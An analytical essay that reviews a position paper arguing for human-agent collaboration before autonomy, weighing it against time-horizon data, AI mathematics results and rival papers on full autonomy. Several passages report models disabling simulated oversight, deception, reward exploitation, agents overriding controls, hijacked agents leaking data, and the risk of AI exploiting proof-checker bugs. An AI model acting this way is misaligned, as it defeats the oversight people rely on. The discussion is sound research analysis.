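Developers can make an agent collaborative by prompting it, fine-tuning the model on examples, or using reinforcement learning. Zou and colleagues describe each method's strengths and weaknesses but do not test the methods against each other on the same task.

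Prompting is the most common way to shape an agent's behaviour. The developer writes the desired behaviour into the agent's instructions, for example by telling it to show its plan first and to ask about any sudden jump in the data. Prompting needs little or no training and is easy to change. Magentic-UI and similar systems also add people's corrections to the prompt while the agent works. But the agent's behaviour can depend on small details of wording, the developer has limited control over it, and the agent has trouble carrying what it learned in one session into the next.

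In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects records of people editing, revising or clarifying an agent's work and trains the model further on them. XtraGPT, which revises academic papers, was trained on revisions. The agent's behaviour becomes more consistent and lasts across sessions, but the developer has to pay for the data and the training, and the model picks up the gaps and biases in the records. An agent trained on transport analysts' corrections might learn to flag jumps in passenger counts but miss the same problem in hospital admissions.

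Reinforcement learning treats the whole exchange as a series of decisions and rewards the agent for how it turns out. The agent can learn that a question now is worth the interruption if it prevents a bad report an hour later. ReHAC uses this method to train agents to choose when a person should step in. The reward is difficult to set because someone has to decide how much a better report is worth compared with another interruption, and a poor choice trains the wrong behaviour. The method also needs many practice interactions and the training can be unstable, so many developers start with prompting or fine-tuning and add reinforcement learning afterwards.

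### What the field leaves out

Zou and colleagues criticize most research for being agent-centred. People evaluate and correct the agent, but the agent rarely watches what the person is doing, points out a mistake or suggests a better approach. In ConvCodeWorld, a test of coding agents, the human is a scripted source of feedback and has no work of their own for the agent to help with. In a more equal system, the agent might have warned the transport analyst that the installation date for the new counters didn't match the authority's records.

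They add that this reduces people to passive evaluators, but their own figures don't quite support that. Guidance appears in 64% of the papers and evaluative feedback in only 33%, so people guide the agent more often than they evaluate its work. The complaint about direction still holds, because guidance also goes from the person to the agent. It still applied a year after they first made it, when *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026) observed that in many collaborations agents respond to instructions and don't actively infer what their partners intend.

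A second gap concerns simulated users. Real participants are expensive, so many researchers have a language model play the human. Zou and colleagues point out that such a model has far more knowledge than an ordinary person and seldom makes grammatical errors or has trouble explaining a request. They wrote that the size of the difference was unknown, but two studies from 2026 have measured it.

Both used τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer service requests from a simulated customer. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in its 165 tasks, then scored 31 models out of 100 on how closely they matched those people in the same role. The score combines six measures. Four cover how users talk, share information, seek clarification and react to errors, and two cover how often the agent succeeds and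 how users rate it. The best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their details at the start, and changed course without complaint when the agent made a mistake, whereas people pushed back. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulation creates an "easy mode" that inflates agents' success rates. Models that were better in general were not reliably better at imitating users, except within OpenAI's GPT series. The human participants were also role-playing, since they followed a written brief and had no flight or order of their own at stake.

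Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the choice of simulator matters too. When they changed only the model playing the customer, the agent's success rate ranged from 67% to 76%. They then gave 18 of the tasks to people in four countries. With participants in the United States, the agent did worse than in simulation on moderately difficult tasks but better on the hardest ones. The improvement on the hardest tasks may come partly from how the researchers chose them. The agent had failed these tasks in all five simulated attempts, and tasks picked for a run of failures tend to go better when anyone tries them again.

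The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (51% of tasks) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39%), and the simulation predicted its results less accurately for the second group. A single simulated user would hide that difference. These findings also apply to HAS-Bench, because GPT-4.1 plays its human participants by default. Wu and colleagues tried other simulators on a subset of tasks, but that test can't show whether the models share the same faults.

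The third gap is in measuring the effort that collaboration requires of people. Researchers usually report whether the agent got the task right. The evaluation of CoELA, a system of cooperating household agents, measured how efficiently objects were moved but not how much effort a person spent coordinating with it. Zou and colleagues want researchers to record the time people spend on feedback, how often they give it, how much mental work it takes, and how hard it is to find and fix the agent's errors. Without these figures, a system that produces a slightly better report but takes up an hour of the analyst's day looks like a plain improvement.

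Some newer work records part of this. HAS-Bench measures the number of turns in a conversation and the share of steps taken by the simulated human. These measures indicate how often the agent would have interrupted a real person, but a simulated one doesn't get tired or lose track of other work. Zhou and colleagues asked their real participants to rate the number of questions and the effort of answering them, which is closer to what the survey recommends.

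Zou and colleagues also find that safety and privacy get too little attention. Their example is MINT, a benchmark that measures how much agents gain from tools and feedback over several turns. Its analysis doesn't cover whether an attacker could use these exchanges to insert malicious code or extract data.

### Other maps of the field

Zou and colleagues describe their survey as the first comprehensive one on these systems, though some of its subject matter is older. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), a general survey of agents, discussed different kinds of human feedback. It also noted that directing an agent one instruction at a time places heavy demands on people, and suggested letting the agent work alone and ask for feedback only in certain circumstances.

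The later survey describes each system by a fixed set of labels, which makes systems easy to compare but says little about how control moves during a task. Vats, Nizam and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Human-AI Collaboration with Large Foundation Models*, give this more attention. They describe five patterns:

- A person steers the AI through instructions and corrections.
- The AI supports a person who makes the final decision.
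- Either side may propose, criticise or redirect the work.
- Control passes between them as the situation changes.
- A person oversees agents that carry out a long process.

For each pattern, they list typical risks and safeguards. For instance, control may pass to a person too late, too often or when the person isn't ready, so they recommend escalation rules and checks that the person is prepared. They also cover law, fairness and the effects on workers' jobs and skills, which the survey by Zou and colleagues mostly doesn't cover. However, their scope is much wider than LLM agents, and they say they didn't select papers systematically. They also don't classify feedback and timing in as much detail as Zou and colleagues do.

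Park and colleagues' seven stages offer another way to follow a task over time, including loops such as a developer's return from reviewing to teaching, but their evidence comes only from programming. Wang and Lu (2025), in *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure*, make the work process a separate layer of the system that people and agents can both inspect and change as their goals develop. Zou and colleagues have headings for who acts when and how messages travel, but none for a shared record of the plan and its progress. With such a record, the analyst in the bus report could return from the meeting and see at once what was finished and what was waiting for an answer.

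The survey also leaves out whether the participants understand each other. It can class an exchange as a decentralized, synchronous conversation even if the person has completely misjudged what the agent can do. *From Human-Human Collaboration to Human-Agent Collaboration* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating agents like remote human colleagues. Researchers could then draw on decades of work about how people at a distance build trust, stay aware of what others are doing and establish common ground, the knowledge that each side can assume the other shares. The paper is a workshop proposal, so it sets out questions and has no results. Agents may also differ from remote colleagues in ways that limit the comparison, and the proposal includes this as a topic for study.

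Tong breaks this shared understanding into four parts: the task, the equipment, the abilities of each team member, and who should do what. The analyst's agent lacked an understanding of the equipment when it mistook the jump in the counts for real growth. Tong also reports that Shneiderman objects to thinking of AI as a teammate. Shneiderman prefers the term "supertools" because the language of teamwork can obscure who is responsible. The Human Agency Scale has only one dimension, so it has no obvious level for Shneiderman's example of the digital camera, where automation and human control are both high.

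## The argument for developing human-agent systems first

In June 2025, Zou and colleagues described an "autonomy-first" mindset among researchers and companies, who assumed that less human involvement was always better. Their case against it comes down to five claims:

1. Autonomous agents are unreliable. Language models produce plausible but invented statements, known as hallucinations, so an unsupervised agent is a poor choice for medical diagnosis, financial decisions or running critical infrastructure.
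2. Autonomous agents mishandle ambiguous goals. People's instructions often leave things out, and an agent without the context may guess wrongly and act on the guess.
3. Nobody is clearly accountable for an autonomous agent. The law doesn't hold the agent itself responsible, and it can be hard to say whether its developer or its deployer should answer for the harm.
4. Human participation repairs all three faults. A person can correct an invention as it appears, explain what an instruction meant, and serve as the responsible party.
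5. Developers should therefore put human-agent systems first, and measure progress by how well a system works with people instead of how independent it is.

The paper briefly surveys other researchers' systems in seven fields and reports no experiment of its own. Some machine-generated summaries wrongly credit it with one, perhaps because the abstract says the paper will show that people and AI together handle complex tasks better than AI alone. The paper mentions FinArena, for example, which pairs LLM agents with experienced investors, but gives no figure for how much the investors added. The claim that people repair these faults therefore needs support from studies of people and agents working together.

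The conclusion also goes further than the premises. Zou and colleagues object to *deploying* fully autonomous agents in complex real-world settings "at this stage of development", but their title is about what developers should build first. A company could agree about deployment, sell only supervised agents, and still spend most of its research budget on agents that work alone in test environments. To rule that out, Zou and colleagues would have to argue that work on autonomy crowds out work on collaboration, or that companies release whatever they build. Either might be true, but they don't argue for either.

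The proposed measure of progress has a similar problem. If the faults are temporary and collaboration is a remedy for them, it stops being the obvious measure once they are gone. Zou and colleagues accept that the best amount of human involvement will fall as AI improves, and they describe a responsible path towards "increasingly autonomous systems". Yet they write in their abstract that the most promising future for AI does not lie in systems that take over human roles. That is a view about what AI is for, which they could still hold even if agents stopped making mistakes.

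### How errors compound

A chatbot's invented fact does little damage if the user notices it, but an agent may act on the invention, and every later step then starts from the mistake. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task, then the chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*. For any *p* below 1, this chance shrinks as the task gets longer.

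| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would fail most 100-step tasks. The same formula explains how agents can improve so quickly. At 99%, the chance of success drops to one half after about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, after about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step therefore lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

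METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that early agents often struggled more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

The calculation underestimates the success rate of agents that notice their own mistakes. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but finds and fixes nine out of ten, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's technical paper on the same work, lists adapting to mistakes among the main reasons agents became able to handle longer tasks, along with greater reliability and better reasoning. But the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts published in February 2026, says that leading systems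 still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

Errors aren't independent either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how an agent using GPT-5, a 2025 model, did on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the errors were all random, nearly all the tasks would have had mixed results. Many of the failures came from tasks the agent couldn't do at all, and running it again wouldn't help with those. A person who knew which tasks they were could do them instead of giving them to the agent.

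The formula can also be used to estimate how much a human checker might help, which depends on how well the person checks. Suppose the agent gets 99% of its steps right, and a person inspects the work after every ten steps and sends back any block with a mistake in it. If the person spots every mistake, a 100-step task always succeeds, but it takes ten inspections and about one repeated block. If the person misses half of the faulty blocks, the task succeeds about 60% of the time, which is much better than the 37% without inspection but still far too low for a hospital.

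### How reliable agents are in late 2026

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that an agent completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which was among the leading models when Zou and colleagues published their paper. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year but decided by March that this was much too low. Faisal reported that by November the latest models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown more than twentyfold since o3.

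The growth in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. In May 2026 METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable, and its November update added much longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error in those human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

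Equal growth in task length doesn't always mean equal growth in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Beyond thirty minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early progress somewhat less impressive, but o3 was already past the range where length made little difference, so the finding gives little reason to discount the gains since Zou and colleagues wrote.

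A better reason for caution is that these horizons are the task lengths at which agents fail half the time. METR also reports horizons at 80% success, but not at 99%, which would require many more tasks, all very short. As a rough estimate from the compounding formula, an agent with a constant chance of going wrong per hour of work and a 50% horizon of 40 hours would be 80% reliable on tasks of up to about 13 hours and 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes. Real agents don't follow the formula exactly, and METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate. Even so, someone who can tolerate only one failure in a hundred has to give agents much shorter tasks than the 50% horizons suggest.

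Agents also do worse on real work than on benchmarks. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents at OpenAI finish 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared company data with the task lengths, or horizons, expected from the models' general capability scores. At 80% success, the expected horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from estimating horizons from capability scores instead of measuring them. But that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, which is also consistent with the 46% completion rate at OpenAI.

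Zou and colleagues base most of their argument about reliability on hallucination. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that hallucinations had become less likely, but that leading models still gave confident wrong answers at significant rates. In one study they cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. An unsupervised agent can file a form or send an e-mail that contains a wrong answer.

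Developers can get an agent to invent fewer facts without putting a person in the loop, for example by letting it look things up in a database. According to Bengio and colleagues, such methods make failures less likely but usually don't eliminate them.

They concluded that systems had become more reliable but still commonly made mistakes on complex tasks, and that no combination of methods ensured the reliability that critical fields require. They considered agents riskier than chatbots because people have fewer chances to step in before a failure does harm. Their report predates the current models, and they thought agents could not yet plan and book travel. Some of their assessment is out of date, but the newer figures don't show that agents have reached the reliability that a hospital or a power grid needs. The first premise is now much weaker for well-specified work that someone can check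 or redo, but it still holds where a single failure would be very damaging.

### What only the user knows

The premise about ambiguous goals covers two problems. An agent may fail to use the evidence it has about what the user means, or that evidence may not be anywhere the agent can look.

The transport analyst's bus report contains both. The autonomous agent treated a sudden jump in the passenger counts as real growth. A better model would probably identify the jump as suspicious, and might discover the new counters if it had access to the authority's maintenance records. But the director may have privately ruled out free travel for adults, or the authority may prefer to publish no estimate rather than one it might have to withdraw. A model of any ability could miss these facts, because nobody has written them down. It could guess from what other transport authorities tend to want, and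 might often be right, but the analyst would be relying on the guess without knowing that the agent had made one.

Users also have goals they haven't settled yet. Zou and colleagues point to research and creative work, where people refine what they want as results come in. An analyst who sees that free travel mostly replaced walking may decide that the report should be about health. No question at the start would have revealed that, because the analyst didn't know it either.

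The long time horizons provide little evidence about any of this. METR designed its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. People and agents get the same instructions, and neither has the background that a professional picks up on the job. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, who would need longer than an experienced colleague. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. Most of the progress since 2025 has thus been on tasks from which METR had deliberately removed the ambiguity.

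Training may explain part of the difference. According to Newsroom America, which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers find it harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction. The AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff found useless were this kind of work. The models may have shown poor judgment, which better training might fix, or they may have lacked context, since METR's staff presumably have standards for evaluations that they have never put into words. The models' weakness at scoring philosophical arguments looks more like poor judgment, because most of what a reader needs to score an argument is in the argument itself.

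OpenAI's researchers divide the work along similar lines. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to deploy a system. This is one company's account of itself, and it partly describes a policy, since OpenAI says it also wants the automated researcher it plans to have by March 2028 to work under human supervision. Even so, OpenAI has a strong incentive to automate whatever it can, yet it reports that people still choose the goals.

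So better models weaken the ambiguity premise but don't remove it. The premise still supports letting the agent contact its user, but that doesn't always require the user to take part throughout. If the agent is missing a budget or a deadline, it can ask at the start and then work alone for a week. Regular contact is needed only when goals change along the way.

### The case against full autonomy at any time

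Four months earlier, in February 2025, Mitchell and colleagues had gone further, arguing that nobody should develop agents with complete freedom to write and run their own code.

To reach this conclusion, they collected statements from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies, news articles and research about what agents are and what good or harm agents might do. They grouped these statements under 14 values and judged how each value is affected as people hand over more control. They marked some risks as inherent, meaning the risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level of autonomy.

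| Effect of more autonomy, in their judgment | Values |
|---|---|
| Risk grows | Flexibility, privacy, safety, security |
| An inherent risk grows | Accuracy, consistency, humanlikeness, trust, truthfulness |
| Risks and benefits both grow | Assistiveness, efficiency, relevance |
| Risks and benefits both grow, on top of an inherent risk | Equity, sustainability |

Accuracy illustrates the reasoning. In a simple agent, a false belief leads to the wrong choice of tool. In a multi-step agent, the errors cascade, much as in the compounding calculation. In a fully autonomous agent, nothing limits how far the result can stray from what people wanted. Harm to one value can also lead to harm to another. If an attacker hijacks an agent and extracts confidential data, the victim loses privacy and may then lose money or reputation when the attacker uses the data.

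Their finding that risk grows as people cede control is a considered judgment. They didn't count incidents or compare agents at different levels. Some of their classifications are also debatable. They list accuracy among the growing risks, although they also say that more autonomy makes an accurate system more useful. For humanlikeness, they write that agents at every level carry the benefits and risks, which gives no reason to think that the risk increases. Still, it is plausible that risk generally grows with autonomy. An agent that can do more without asking can do more harm without anyone noticing, and a hijacked agent can do more damage if it has broad access.

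A risk that rises steadily with autonomy doesn't by itself justify banning the highest level. The same reasoning could support banning any level, or accepting the highest one if the benefits rose faster. Mitchell and colleagues therefore need a reason to treat the highest level differently. Their reason is that an agent that writes its own code is no longer limited to what its developers foresaw, and it might override the controls on it. Further gains in autonomy could then be impossible to reverse.

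They add that they find "no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents". This is the weakest part of the argument, because their own review says that assistiveness and efficiency improve with autonomy, and they don't explain why the improvement should stop at full autonomy. Their better point is that semi-autonomous systems can deliver much of the same benefit at less risk, depending on the task and on what the people actually do.

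As a warning, they recall a nuclear false alarm that they date to 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The story supports human control over irreversible decisions, but people could catch the error only because they had a second source of information to check the faulty display against.

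Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues reached a similar position through a different argument in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (July 2025). They use a three-level scale from 1990. At level 1 a system achieves the objectives people set, at level 2 it adapts to changes in its environment, and at level 3 it develops its own objectives. They define fully autonomous AI as level 3 AI "without responsible human oversight". They don't oppose autonomy short of that, and they leave each field to decide what responsible oversight involves.

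They offer twelve arguments. Several concern what they call misaligned values. For example, an AI system might replace its assigned goal with a harmful one, or earn high scores in training through behaviour that nobody intended. They cite laboratory tests from 2024 in which models, strongly nudged to pursue a goal, tried to disable their oversight controls. Other arguments concern hacking, job losses, and people who trust AI blindly. They also cite a count of AI incidents in the international press by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The count stayed below 100 for about seven years, then climbed past 600 after February 2023. This argument is weak, because press reports increase when more people use a technology and more journalists write about it, and the count includes AI of every kind.

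The evidence on control is more relevant but harder to interpret. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that experiments had produced simple examples of deception and of models disabling simulated oversight, but that models did not yet have the abilities needed for a real loss of control. They also reported that experts disagreed deeply about whether this would ever happen. Someone who takes the danger seriously can prefer to keep a person in charge even if loss of control is unlikely, as long as it would be irreversible.

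### A deferral or a prohibition

The three papers are natural allies, but they object to different things for different lengths of time.

| | What they oppose | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Deploying agents that complete tasks without human intervention in complex real-world settings | At this stage of development |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Developing agents that write and run code beyond predefined constraints | Permanently |
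| Adewumi and colleagues | AI that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight | Permanently |

The deferral is broader than either prohibition because it also covers unattended agents with a fixed set of tools. It is temporary, while the prohibitions have no end date. Mitchell and colleagues say that people should always keep some control, even over an artificial general intelligence that could do everything a person can. Adewumi and colleagues consider a time limit and reject it because they think some of their arguments will always apply.

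They don't say which arguments those are, but job losses must be one of them. They want people to stay involved even where full automation is possible and profitable, because it is humane and gives workers time to learn new skills. Better models strengthen that argument, and may also strengthen the one about misplaced trust, since Mitchell and colleagues observe that people are more likely to believe a system's errors if it is usually right. Ethical dilemmas persist as well, because people disagree about the answers and a more capable model can't settle the disagreement. By contrast, bias and the exploitation of flawed training rewards are technical problems that researchers could reduce, though a more capable model doesn't automatically have fewer of them.

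Better models most directly weaken Zou and colleagues' premise that agents are unreliable, which has already weakened a lot since 2025. They also partly weaken the premise about ambiguity. The lack of clear accountability is a legal problem, so someone harmed by even a nearly perfect agent could still have nobody to sue. If the case for collaboration depended only on unreliability, each new generation of models would weaken it. The other premises make the case last longer, but they only support consulting users and naming a responsible person, which is less than the full partnership Zou and colleagues have in mind.

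Mitchell and colleagues' case for a ban is more about control than competence. An agent that writes flawless code could still get past its constraints, so higher benchmark scores don't answer their objection. Verification might answer it, and they call for methods to confirm that an agent cannot override the limits people set. If engineers could confirm this for an agent that writes its own code, the agent would no longer be acting beyond predefined constraints, and the ban wouldn't apply to it.

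A deferral also needs a criterion for when it should end, and Zou and colleagues give no threshold. The date is unlikely to be the same for every job. OpenAI's figures suggest that an argument based on reliability might soon stop applying to checking training runs, but its agents still fail three out of four complex tasks in inference code.

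## The case for autonomy and the right amount of human involvement

Deferring autonomy also has drawbacks. Suppose an agent needs ten hours for a task and has 20 questions for its user, and it waits half an hour on average for each answer. The task takes 20 hours in all. If a new model works ten times as fast, the agent's part takes one hour but the user's answers still take ten, so the task takes 11 hours, which is less than twice as fast as before.

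### What people add to the bill

Supervision also limits scale. A company can run a thousand copies of an agent almost as easily as ten, but it can't expand its staff as easily. If its agents complete 10,000 tasks a day and each takes a person five minutes to check, the company needs about 104 people checking for eight hours a day.

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues for automating scientific research. King believes that science must become much more productive to deal with climate change, cancer and future pandemics, and that AI is the only feasible way to achieve this. King expects AI to make science "faster, cheaper, more systematic and more reproducible". If King is right, delaying automation would harm patients waiting for undiscovered treatments, among others.

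King's own work included Adam, a robot that studied yeast genetics in the 2000s. Adam stored competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that could tell them apart, carried them out with laboratory robots, and revised the probability of each hypothesis based on the results. Machines like this don't tire, and King imagines thousands of AI scientists working on a single problem. If a person had to approve every experiment, the AI scientists could run experiments only as fast as that person approved them.

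Part of King's case applies only to science. Nature may be hard to understand, but it doesn't try to deceive the investigator, whereas an agent working in business or politics may meet people who do. King also accepts that AI scientists could automate error, concentrate scientific power and connect reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. King adds that people are still better at identifying which questions are important. King's overall argument is for automating most of the work, and it leaves room for people to choose the goals.

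Another objection to human involvement is that people make mistakes. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that feedback can be noisy, biased, inconsistent or wrong, and that it could make an agent's work worse. A wrong date for the new passenger counters would have made the bus report worse. Agents might do better to learn from structured data, or from self-play, in which a system practises against copies of itself.

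Claims about savings need some care, though. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a widely repeated claim that AI models complete professional tasks about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than experts. That claim counts only the cost of running the model, but someone also has to specify the task, check the result and fit it into the rest of the work.

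### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the hardest case for the priority claim because people's role in finding proofs shrank so much in just over a year. In September 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, on working with GPT-5. The model got something wrong, Aaronson explained how he knew, and after a few rounds it produced something better. Aaronson thought AI almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper but could help an expert who was stuck. His work with GPT-5 was much like the collaboration Zou and colleagues describe.

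On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

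A month later, the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson had posed with a colleague in the late 2000s. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer answering yes-or-no questions about random data can't do so with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day. Four outside researchers then read it and sent comments. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson writes that he believed the proof before he understood it, because a computer had checked it and other experts had worked through it.

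People became involved late in another November result, a faster method for finding the way to connect a network with the lowest total weight. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes its three authors as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They then verified and simplified the argument.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about how prime numbers are distributed, involved more collaboration. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, approached it through repeated attempts with the company's model Claude. Alpöge's expertise played a major role, but it is hard to know whether Claude would have found the proof without him.

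These results count against the proposal to measure progress in AI by how well systems work with people. By that measure, a system that solves a famous problem from one prompt represents less progress than one that needs a mathematician's help and uses it well. The results don't contradict Zou and colleagues' objection to deployment in complex real-world settings, because proving a theorem isn't that kind of deployment.

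### Why cheap checking matters

The OpenAI system made progress on roughly 9% of the about 4,000 problems it was given. An insurer couldn't use an agent that settled only 9% of claims correctly, because someone would have to check every claim to find the correct ones. In mathematics, a low success rate matters much less if a computer can identify the correct results.

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs that a computer can check step by step. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof, so a failed attempt costs little more than the computing time. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that an average result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each failed attempt cost as much, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem it made progress on.

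Checking also keeps errors from spreading. When Leech and colleagues wrote, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. The rest relied on ordinary text, some of which was wrong. One manuscript contained a sign error that also invalidated a construction used in two others (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Aaronson (2026) observed in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by 20 November several AI results had been retracted, none of which had come with a Lean certificate.

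People still have to check some things, though far fewer than before. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but people need to check that this statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. In October, OpenAI's model proved a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis in a 199-page paper. The formal statement takes up nine lines and uses a standard definition, so a person can check what the model proved without reading the proof. Lean must also be sound. Past bugs in Lean have allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and Aaronson wants such bugs fixed urgently because an AI system could exploit them.

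An agent can therefore work without a human collaborator, as long as a reliable check catches its errors before anyone depends on its output. Few jobs have a check as good as the Lean proof checker. Software tests detect only the faults that someone thought to test for, and no program can confirm that free bus travel caused people to drive less. Mathematics also avoids most of the ambiguity in other work, since people had stated many of these problems precisely decades earlier.

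### The position paper's model

Zou and colleagues offer a formula for weighing these considerations. The utility of an agent system is

U = V·S − C_h − C_e

where V is the value of each successful task, S is the success rate between 0 and 1, C_h is the cost of the people involved, and C_e is the cost of errors, including damage to reputation and to society. The best amount of human involvement, h*, is the amount that makes U as large as possible. More involvement raises C_h, but it may also raise S and lower C_e.

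They use this formula to answer the case for autonomy. They write that autonomous agents keep C_h low but may cause much larger error costs. They believe the best balance currently requires significant human participation. But they don't estimate any of the quantities in the formula, so the formula alone doesn't support that belief.

They reply that accidents, lawsuits and lost trust can cost far more than human labour. This argument is persuasive for high-stakes work but has little bearing on ordinary office tasks.

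They concede that delay rules out human involvement in some time-critical applications. For many complex tasks, however, they think a higher success rate justifies a short delay, and they suggest that agents do many subtasks alone and consult people only at critical points. This design is sensible, but fairly close to what many supporters of autonomy want.

On noisy feedback, they argue that even imperfect advice often contains knowledge the model lacks, while an agent without human feedback may repeat its own biases. This comparison is incomplete because an agent can get corrections from other sources, as when Lean corrected OpenAI's model without any human feedback. Their argument is stronger for facts that only the user knows, because automated checks can't supply them.

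### When review pays for itself

The formula treats error costs as a separate quantity, but they must depend on how often the agent fails. If L is the average loss from a failure, then

C_e = (1 − S)·L

Substituting this into the formula gives

U = S·(V + L) − L − C_h

Each additional success is worth V + L, because it both produces the value and avoids the loss. Human review therefore pays only if

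(gain in S) × (V + L) > C_h

Suppose an insurer uses an agent to settle small claims. A correct decision is worth 100 dollars to the company, a wrong one costs it 200 dollars in appeals and corrections, and an employee's review of a decision costs 15 dollars. The agent gets 80% of claims right on its own and 92% with review.

- Without review, U = 100 × 0.80 − 200 × 0.20 = 40.
- With review, U = 100 × 0.92 − 15 − 200 × 0.08 = 61.

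Review is clearly worthwhile. Now suppose the company installs a better model that gets 96% right alone, and review raises this to 97%.

- Without review, U = 100 × 0.96 − 200 × 0.04 = 88.
- With review, U = 100 × 0.97 − 15 − 200 × 0.03 = 76.

The employee still prevents some mistakes, but each review costs 15 dollars and saves only 3 dollars on average. A review would pay for itself only if a wrong decision cost more than 1,400 dollars.

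The second case also assumes a less effective reviewer, and the reviewer's effectiveness can matter as much as the agent's. The employee eliminated 60% of the failures in the first case but only 25% in the second, which could happen if the remaining mistakes are harder to spot. If the employee still eliminated 60%, the success rate would reach 98.4% and each review would be worth about 7 dollars. Review would still lose money unless a failure cost more than 525 dollars.

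Even a perfect reviewer stops being worth the money once too few failures remain. With V at 100 and C_h at 15, that point depends on L as follows.

| Loss per failure | Smallest gain in success rate that pays for review | Agent's success rate above which no review pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 percentage points | 85% |
| 200 | 5 percentage points | 95% |
| 1,400 | 1 percentage point | 99% |
| 14,900 | 0.1 percentage points | 99.9% |

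The same calculation can include delay. In the first case, review leaves the insurer 21 dollars better off per claim, but that advantage disappears if waiting for the employee reduces the value of a correct decision by more than about 23 dollars.

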